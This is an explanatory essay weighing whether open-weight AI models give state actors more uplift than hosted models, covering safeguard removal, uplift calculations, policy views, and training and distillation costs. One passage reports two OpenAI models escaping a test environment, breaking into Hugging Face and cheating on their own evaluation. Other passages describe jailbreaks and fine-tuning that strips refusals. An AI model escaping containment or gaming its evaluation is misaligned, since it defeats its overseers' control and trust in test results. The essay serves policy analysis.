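# Do open-weight AI models help state actors more than hosted models do?

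## Open-weight models, hosted models and the meaning of uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people can use it only through a service that the provider can log, limit or cut off. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are hosted. The most capable open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. These models generally trail the best American hosted models by some months.

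A state actor is a government body, such as an intelligence service, or a group working for one, such as a contractor. It can use either an open-weight or a hosted language model to write propaganda or help break into computer networks. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024 that hostile governments could build open models into their military and intelligence work. It is harder to say whether releasing an open-weight model gives such a government anything it lacked, because it may be able to open an account with a hosted service under a false name, hire more people, or keep using the model it downloaded last year.

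### What a download changes

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who obtains the weights has the model without needing the resources to build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, which is why specialists avoid the term "open source" for these models, but neither is needed to run the model.

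Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. The developer of a downloaded model doesn't see the users or their requests by default, though someone else may. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes running a model on one's own machines, on rented general-purpose cloud servers, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. The operator of such a platform knows which model its customer is running and could work with the developer to monitor its use. Some developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, also sell hosted access to them. An agency that uses DeepSeek's own service is using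 a hosted model, and a Chinese company can keep a log of its questions. A state gains secrecy by running the weights on machines it controls.

Hosted access can also end overnight, whereas an agency with a model's weights on its own disks can keep running it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and American customers lost access too. Fable 5 came back about two weeks later, as Bove (2026) reported in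 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Open weights also give users more freedom to change the model. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training for a chosen purpose, but they limit what customers can do with it. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model on any language or set of files, and can remove the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open models, such as content filters, as trivial to disable. Refusals that developers train into the model last somewhat longer, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make them harder to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management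 Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, note that one capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. An estimate of what a state could do with an open-weight model should therefore almost entirely discount its built-in refusals. Safeguards on hosted models also fail at times, but the provider can repair them and close the user's account.

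Hosted models look better on hardware costs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running the open-weight DeepSeek V3 locally took eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost at least $256,000 at early-2025 prices, not including the servers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model of the time, cost $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). An agency would have had to generate about 17 billion tokens, enough for about 17 million short news articles, before it spent as much on Claude as on the chips. Cost alone would seldom lead a propaganda office to buy its own machines.

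The largest models have grown since. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At one byte per parameter, plus the extra fifth of memory that Solaiman and colleagues allow for running a model, it would need 24 H200 chips, which would cost roughly $770,000 at the same prices. That is a modest sum for a national intelligence service but a large one for a small contractor. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the biggest open-weight models will concentrate among well-resourced actors, so hardware requirements are least likely to stop states. Smaller open-weight models run on a personal device.

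Last, a developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find open models, can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual misuse. But an intelligence service needs only one copy, which it can download on the day of release.

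### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves, or how much less it pays, with a given model than with its best alternative. As a formula:

U = V(best option with the release) − V(best option without it)

V is the value of the result to the state, minus the money and time spent and the risk of exposure. The risk of exposure is the chance that someone detects the operation multiplied by the damage that would follow, such as sanctions or a lost foothold in a foreign network. The last term of the formula is the counterfactual, what the state would have done if the developer had not released the weights.

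Two invented cases show how much uplift depends on the counterfactual. In the first, a propaganda office wants 10,000 articles for a set of fake news sites, and a company releases a powerful open-weight model. In the second, an intelligence service wants to sort stolen files in a language that few of its staff can read, and the newly released open-weight model is much weaker than the hosted ones. Sending the files to a foreign company might reveal the theft, so the hosted option has a large exposure cost. Each cell gives the value of the result minus the costs of money, time and exposure, in thousands of dollars.

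| Option | Propaganda articles | Stolen files |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 − 300 − 30 = 170 | 300 − 190 − 10 = 100 |
| Hosted model | 520 − 20 − 80 = 420 | 900 − 20 − 800 = 80 |
| Older open-weight model | 490 − 65 − 10 = 415 | 150 − 100 − 10 = 40 |
| Newly released open-weight model | 500 − 60 − 10 = 430 | 600 − 150 − 10 = 440 |
| **Uplift from the release** | 430 − 420 = **10** | 440 − 100 = **340** |

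The propaganda office gets almost no uplift from an excellent model because it already had a close substitute. The intelligence service gains a great deal, even though its model's output is worth a third less than the hosted model's.

The uplift of 340 depends heavily on the guess of 800 for the expected cost of exposure. Suppose the service learns to disguise its accounts and that cost drops to 500. The hosted option is then worth 380, and the uplift shrinks to 60. If the cost fell below 440, the service would use the hosted model, and the release would add nothing. So the uplift from open weights depends partly on how well the providers of *hosted* models detect and ban state users. If they catch nobody, open weights add little, at least where the hosted model does the job better.

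If everything else stays the same, U cannot be negative, because a state can always ignore a release. But defenders may also benefit from the release. Tse and colleagues list vulnerability research and incident response among the uses of open-weight models, and if defenders repair their systems faster than attackers find ways in, a state's hacking service may end up worse off than before. U is also specific to one task and one actor. The same model can be worth nothing to a state's propaganda office and a lot to its hackers, so nobody should expect a single figure for how much open models help states.

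### Three comparisons that people confuse

In the propaganda case, the new model is worth 260 more than working without AI, 15 more than the open-weight model the office already had, and 10 more than a hosted model. All three figures are correct, so a writer could choose one to make the release look dangerous or harmless. The uplift is the smallest figure, 10, because a state without the new model would use its next best option, the hosted model.

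Many experiments on AI misuse compare access to a model with no access to AI. In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered questions about biosecurity. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone. The models Zhang names from that trial, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were all hosted. This result is good evidence that AI helps novices, but it doesn't show what publishing any weights would add. It is also weaker evidence about state hacking units, whose members are not novices.

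Comparing *an open model with a hosted model* isolates what a user gains by downloading (privacy, permanence and freedom from safeguards) and any capability the user loses. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested the model against one of the company's leading closed models on practical knowledge of biology. By Zhang's account, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower. A gap that small suggests that a user who switched to the open model would lose little capability in that subject. But a test score covers only capability. Much of the remaining difference lies in the risk of exposure (the last figure subtracted for each option in the table above), which no benchmark measures.

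The same tests also allowed the third comparison, between *a new open model and the open models already available*. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, performed comparably to gpt-oss-120b. The new model therefore looked like a small gain for someone who already had those two, though Zhang reports that OpenAI's researchers still thought its release could add new biological capabilities. This comparison can also mislead, because every release looks harmless if each is only slightly better than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such increments can add up to a substantial increase in risk.

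In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven commonly cited kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, earlier studies had not clearly assessed the *marginal risk*, their term for the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still lacked systematic baselines.

### Three kinds of state

The fallback also differs between governments, and the usual rankings of attackers capture only part of this difference. One RAND Corporation ranking, which Zhang summarises, has five levels, from amateurs up to top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. It grades the capacity to run an attack, but whether the state has a leading AI developer within reach matters just as much here.

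The United States and China are the clear cases of states with leading AI developers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes the current landscape as American closed models and Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese ministry that wants a strong model can ask a Chinese company for one, so it may already have good access without any public release. A small contractor in a Chinese province may have no such connection, so published weights could matter more to it than to the ministry it works for.

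Some states have skilled hacking or propaganda services but no leading AI developer. North Korea is the clearest example. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, yet no North Korean laboratory is known to train models near the frontier. Iran and Russia also belong in this group, although Russian companies train their own models. These governments have people who could use a model well and good reasons to avoid sending their requests to American providers, so in theory an open-weight release helps them most.

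States with few chips and few skilled staff can copy open weights as cheaply as anyone else, but running and applying the models still takes both. Ethiopia is a reasonable example. During the 2010s Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked attacks on Ethiopian dissidents to spyware that the government had obtained from foreign companies. Many governments without a leading developer already start from open models in their civilian projects, and Just Security argues that most will never be able to afford to build a frontier model from scratch. National efforts to build AI at home are commonly called *sovereign AI*, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports on an index of such projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. In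 covert work, however, a government with no experienced hackers may download a model that writes fluent propaganda and still have nobody who can use its suggestions to break into a computer system. CSET also raises the possibility that some governments will find open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work and will go to the developer of a closed model instead.

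## Three views on whether open release helps states

People who accept that uplift is a difference still disagree about how large it is for states. On the substitutes view, capable states gain little from a published model because they have substitutes. On the access view, states gain a lot because they have unusually strong reasons to run a model in private. People who take the case-by-case view decline to give a general answer and want each release measured. Most people who make these arguments write about attackers of every sort, so some of their points need adapting before they apply to an intelligence service.

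### The substitutes view

1. A capable state can get a comparable model even if nobody publishes one. It can train a model, copy a stronger one, steal the weights or use a hosted service.
2. The model does only part of the work in a propaganda campaign or a break-in. The state's people, fake accounts, servers and access to targets matter more.
3. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and China's own services could get such models at home.
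4. So publishing weights adds little to what capable states can do. Weaker actors gain more.

This line of thought goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The company first published only the smallest of four versions. It looked for signs of misuse as it released the larger ones, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that this staged release set off a debate among researchers, some of whom still recommend the method.

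Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained OpenAI's reasoning in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills and little money, people who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and highly skilled groups with long-term agendas, such as state-sponsored hackers. They concluded that staged release would "primarily affect the low and middle ends of the actor distribution". They also wrote that "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release". Students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible, and a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing the result.

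The substitutes view takes its point about replication from 2019: if students could rebuild GPT-2, an intelligence service presumably could too. Its proponents added the conclusion that states gain little, which Solaiman and colleagues never drew. They thought state-backed groups were the most likely to have "the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2", and they admitted that such groups were very hard to observe. Their monitoring found no direct misuse, but it covered public forums, where intelligence services don't usually discuss their plans. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

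Replication has also become far more expensive since then, so an argument that once applied to any government with a few good programmers now applies to far fewer.

It may be cheaper to copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training one's own model on the stronger model's outputs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of two American hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Even if the researchers are right, this shows only that one of China's best AI companies can distil a frontier model. A less capable state would need a decent model to start from, and the obvious choice is an open-weight one, in which case distillation as a substitute for open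 release would itself depend on earlier open releases.

Model weights have leaked before. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta tried to restrict who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release to show that such limits are hard to enforce. But in both cases the developer had chosen to share the model fairly widely, so the leaks provide little evidence about whether North Korea could steal weights that a laboratory keeps on its own guarded servers.

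The second premise, about the rest of the operation, has better support. Social media companies look for fake accounts partly through metadata, such as the addresses accounts connect from, when they post and how they are linked to each other. Better text doesn't hide any of this. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, and expected that a change in how people generate content "will not in itself be sufficient to enable major use".

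Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, roughly the same as real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from the second-largest version to the largest made less difference than going from the 355-million-parameter version to the second-largest. A propaganda office gains little from a model that writes better if readers already believe the text.

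A similar argument exists for hacking. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get the right person to visit the site and then do something useful with the files. An experienced state hacking unit already knows how to do both. One reading, in line with the substitutes view, is that the model supplies only one stage of the attack. Another is that a unit already good at the other stages is best placed to use a new exploit.

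Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that an accidental release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software then followed, which people called Black October. At the end of that month Lambert largely stood by the argument, but admitted to being nervous about it and unsure that "fine" was the right word for the future. The argument is about society as a whole, and a release that left society more or less intact could still be very useful to one intelligence service.

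Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told CNBC that models developed in China made up 41% of downloads from its site over the past year, the largest share of any country (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Downloads measure popularity, not strength, but the strongest open-weight models are also mostly Chinese. Their origin is a good reason to think that open release does little for China's central government, which could get such models anyway, but it is a poor reason to think the same of anyone else. Iran, for example, benefits as much from a Chinese release as from an American one.

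### The access view

1. The provider of a hosted model can see what a state actor asks for, refuse to help and close the account.
2. A state that runs the weights on its own machines escapes all of this. It can also retrain the model for its own purposes and keep it permanently.
3. Running the model privately becomes cheap when the state uses it heavily.
4. States without a leading AI developer have no other easy way to combine these advantages with a strong model.
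5. So open release gives states something that hosting denies them, and these states gain the most.

In July 2026, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI prepared to publish the weights of Kimi K3, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 465* that "most notions of AI policy and AI safety rest on control". Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. A few companies run the strongest models, so governments can ask them to check their customers and filter requests. Once the weights are public, others can run the model without these checks. Clark also expected many good effects, including a boom in new businesses and more "sovereign intelligence" for anyone able to run the model. Hostile governments able to run it would benefit too.

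CSET applies the argument directly to rival states and warns: "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained". It also says that publishing a model partly undoes US limits on China's supply of advanced processors. Those limits are meant partly to make training large models harder, but fine-tuning a published model takes far less computing power than the original training. When CSET was writing, the main worry was that China would use American models such as Meta's. Chinese companies now publish most of the best open-weight models, so the argument fits Russia and Iran better than it fits China.

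Some people who hold this view expect very serious harm. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April 2026 that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile state hackers. Lambert quotes the remark as an example of exaggeration. Mythos was a closed model, so Wiblin was warning about who gets a capability, however they get it. His warning supports the access view only if an open-weight model reaches a similar level.

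The premises differ a good deal in strength, and the strongest is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. NIST, the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, so a state would hardly need to remove them.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's refusals on many different requests. A working jailbreak makes open weights less of an advantage for avoiding refusals, but it doesn't hide a state's requests from the company hosting the model.

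Low cost is the weakest premise. Open-weight models are often cheap to use through a hosted service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on a set of economically useful tasks, against $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. But those prices are for using someone else's computers. To get privacy as well, a state has to run the model on its own machines, and the price stays low only if it keeps them busy.

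The access view also depends on whether the fourth premise, about alternatives, is true of particular states. The premise fits North Korea almost perfectly and the United States hardly at all. People who hold the case-by-case view object to the general claim that open release "helps states" because it ignores this difference.

### The case-by-case view

1. Uplift depends on the task, on the state's own resources and on the date.
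2. Most studies of misuse have measured only part of it.
3. So no general answer exists, and someone has to measure the uplift of each release.

The main source, Kapoor and colleagues, assessed misuse in early 2024 by examining the threat, the existing risk and defences, and what open models change. They reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection (using software to look for security flaws). Attackers had used free tools to do this for years, and closed models offered little protection because a provider can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a company checking its own code. Defenders could also use the same models, and had better access to the systems they were protecting. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable.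 Users could train an open image model on photographs of a particular person, run it on a laptop and share the result with people who had no technical skill.

Neither case is mainly about states, though Kapoor and colleagues list state-sponsored hackers among the users of vulnerability tools. The contrast is still relevant because open weights had the same properties in both cases but the conclusions about risk differed, so those properties alone are not enough to judge risk. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that different kinds of hacking, such as writing malicious software and finding flaws, need separate analyses.

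Their result for vulnerability detection rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. By October 2026 Epoch AI had used an open model to attack Firefox. Epoch's researchers were not malicious, and defenders now have better models too, so this doesn't prove that the marginal risk has become high. But the 2024 result shouldn't be cited as if it applied to GLM-5.3.

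A single model family can change quickly too. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software, Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The company built GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, without training a new model from scratch. A June assessment of GLM-5.2 would have been badly out of date by the end of August.

Others accept the uncertainty without adopting the whole method. CSET makes claims that the access view relies on, but it says of open models and rival nations that "the extent to which it helps them is unclear". It also notes that people who favour publishing today's models may oppose publishing future ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position on policy, favouring release in tiers over a simple choice between open and closed.

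The case-by-case view depends on measurement, and states are especially hard to study. Researchers can give volunteers a model and time them, but they can't do this with a Russian intelligence unit. Solaiman and colleagues had this problem in 2019, when they could watch amateurs talk on forums but had little idea what governments were doing. Developers also have to decide whether to release a model before there is evidence from real use. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can't settle release decisions by itself, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Measuring first is good advice, but for some uses by states the evidence may never arrive.

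### The dispute of August 2026

These disagreements became public after an incident in July. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and exploited previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face and cheat on their own evaluation. Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 records of the attack to analyse. Commercial American models refused to process them because the records contained working attack code and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. "We defended ourselves with an open model", Delangue told CBS on 2 August, as Stan recounts.

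Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, drew a different conclusion from the same model, GLM-5.2. SaferAI had found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Delangue argued that a system which stops one attack can help to stop millions of others. Papadatos called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", in remarks reported by The Next Web. He pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

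Both men were describing a model that never refuses, which was useful to Hugging Face for the same reason it would be useful to a state hacking group. The test results partly support the access view, because they show that GLM-5.2 removes a real obstacle for an attacker who would otherwise depend on Claude. They don't show how often state hackers would have had no alternative to Claude.

Z.ai then launched GLM-5.3 through its own service and held back the weights for about two weeks so that vetted security partners could test it. On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that companies were releasing open-weight models with hacking abilities "only a few months behind the frontier". He wrote that the next one, due at the end of the month, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Most of the post is practical advice for companies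 on securing their systems before attackers catch up. It doesn't name any state or separate states from other attackers, so it is weak evidence for any claim about states in particular.

Delangue (2026) replied on 20 August and largely agreed. Delangue wrote that defenders needed much better tools, through both hosted services and open models, and that the real danger was an imbalance of power and resources between attackers and defenders. Both executives wanted the same surge in defence, but they disagreed about whether new open-weight models would help defenders or attackers more.

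*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* sided with open release and suggested that "the alarm may exceed the threat". It cited a joint test of Kimi K3 in July by the American and British government AI institutes. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. This large gap is evidence against treating Kimi K3 as equal to the frontier in hacking, but not directly about GLM-5.3, which scored well above Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

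Part of this debate dates from the release of GPT-2 in 2019. That year, the developers of GROVER, a fake news generator, argued that publishing such models helps defenders, because the generator was also the best detector of its own output. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but replied that it "enables misuse itself". They also got better detection from a model that doesn't generate text. Hugging Face was more cautious then than it is now, and had decided not to release some of its internal language models.

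Nearly everyone in the dispute had a product to sell or a cause to promote. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Brockman's post recommends its coding agent Codex, its security plugin and its special-access programme for defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also ended with a pitch for its products, though it found no evidence that anyone had staged the incident. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from OpenAI the same month, calls for a global surge in the kind of work that OpenAI's products support.

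Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. At the start of September, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualised revenue, according to Estrada (2026). In July, Nvidia had signed an open letter in favour of American open-weight models, along with more than 200 other companies and organisations. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports Nvidia's warning that government limits on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt the Hugging Face business. SaferAI has no model to sell, but it exists to press for stricter management of AI risks, and a model that refuses nothing supports its case. These interests are a reason to give the test results more weight than the forecasts, though they don't make anyone wrong.

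### Where the views part

The three views make different bets on matters of fact.

1. *What would it take for a state to get a comparable model by itself?* If only the United States and China can train, copy or steal one, the substitutes view fails for most governments. If Iran could do it for a few million dollars, open release matters much less.

2. *How close are open-weight models to the frontier, and how close do they need to be?* AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts two recent ones 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks. A delay of that length could be decisive for one task and irrelevant for another. The access view needs the private model to be good enough for the job.

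3. *Have older models already made disinformation cheap?* If a model from two years ago writes propaganda that readers believe, a new release adds little for that purpose, whichever state downloads it.

4. *Do newer open models get hackers past the stages where they used to get stuck?* The substitutes view predicts that skilled state units will save some time and otherwise carry on as before. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* makes a stronger claim, that AI agents can already run long hacking operations by abusing open-weight models.

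5. *Which models do state-linked groups choose, and can providers stop them?* If these groups keep using hosted services in spite of the logs and the bans, they probably value secrecy less than the access view assumes. If they move to open weights after a provider bans them, the hosted safeguards were costing them something, and published weights gave them a way out.

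## What it takes for a state to get a comparable model by itself

How hard this is depends mostly on which hosted model a government wants to match. As of December 2026, a government can quite cheaply get a private model as good as the best hosted ones of 2024, but very few governments could build one as good as today's best. A government can train a model from scratch, distil one from a hosted model, steal a hosted model's weights, or run an open-weight model. The last option depends on open releases, and distillation usually does too. If no company had ever released its weights, only training and theft would still be possible.

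### Training from scratch

A rule of thumb gives the computation that it takes to train a language model:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

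DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, is a good test of the formula because its developer published unusually full details in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

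Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴, about 12% lower.

DeepSeek reports that the training took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. This fits the estimate, since each chip would have carried out about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is believable for a large training run. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It used 2,048 chips, and the main part of the run took less than two months.

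The $5.6 million figure is therefore sound, but it covers only one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on designs and data, which are usually the larger expense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) used much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. The figure also excludes salaries. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hundred would cost $10 million to $20 million annually. A state that wanted to keep its project secret might also have to buy its chips. At about $32,000 each, the early-2025 price of an H200, 2,048 chips would cost about $65 million, not including servers, cables or a building.

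For that money, DeepSeek built a model, V3, that roughly matched GPT-4o, a hosted model OpenAI had released about seven months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests the two were level overall, though V3 did worse on factual knowledge in English. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks of the period themselves for *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and scored V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5. So in 2024 a well-organised team with a few thousand chips could build a model as good as a recent hosted one.

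Repeating DeepSeek's final training run should be cheaper now. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the cost of the run would fall by a factor of 36 in two years, to about $155,000. This is too optimistic for a defence ministry, because Epoch's trend comes from developers who already know the newest techniques. But DeepSeek and others have published many of their techniques. A medium-sized government can now get enough computing power to train a model of 2024 quality, though it will find it harder to recruit people who have done it before.

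Public institutions have already done training runs of this size. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus-70B on about 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 Nvidia chips for about 6 million chip-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as for DeepSeek-V3, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $12 million. Singapore's national AI programme made one of its SEA-LION models by training Meta's open-weight Llama further on Southeast Asian languages, which took about 76,000 chip-hours, a little over 1% of the Swiss total. Most governments would find Singapore's method more attractive, but it was only possible because Meta had published Llama.

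A state that wanted to match the frontier models of 2026 would probably have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading developers seldom disclose what a single training run costs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to costs on that scale for each model, and company accounts suggest that costs are still growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending goes to serving customers and running experiments, but if a twentieth of the quarter's total went into one model, that model would have cost nearly $500 million.

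The money North Korea stole from Bybit would cover such a bill, but nobody could lawfully sell it the chips. Even rich US allies face a long wait. The European Commission has invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, about 50 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Construction is due to start in early 2027, and The Next Web (2026) found that public funders had firmly committed only about €1 billion of a planned €30 billion. Iran or Russia would have to attempt something similar under sanctions.

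### Distilling a hosted model

To distil a hosted model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, doesn't take much data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. That many tokens from Claude Opus 4.8 would cost a state $100,000 at the list price of $25 per million. The results depend on how good the model being trained already is. When developers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's output, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. The version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Both R1 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight models, so this is weak evidence that a state could do the same without open releases.

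Epoch tentatively judges that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The developer must still build realistic tasks and have its model learn from them by trial and error. The computing for that stage used to be cheap. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on it for its M1 model, according to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

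Epoch adds that the savings can be much larger for someone who wants only a narrow skill. That matters for states because an intelligence service doesn't need a model that is good at everything. A propaganda office could collect news articles in the right style without raising suspicion. A hacking unit would have more trouble, because the answers it would need to copy are the ones hosted models are most likely to refuse to give.

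American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have distilled hosted models on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. After a seven-month joint investigation that began in April 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using "proxy networks and fraudulent accounts" to harvest answers from American models. The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken this way.

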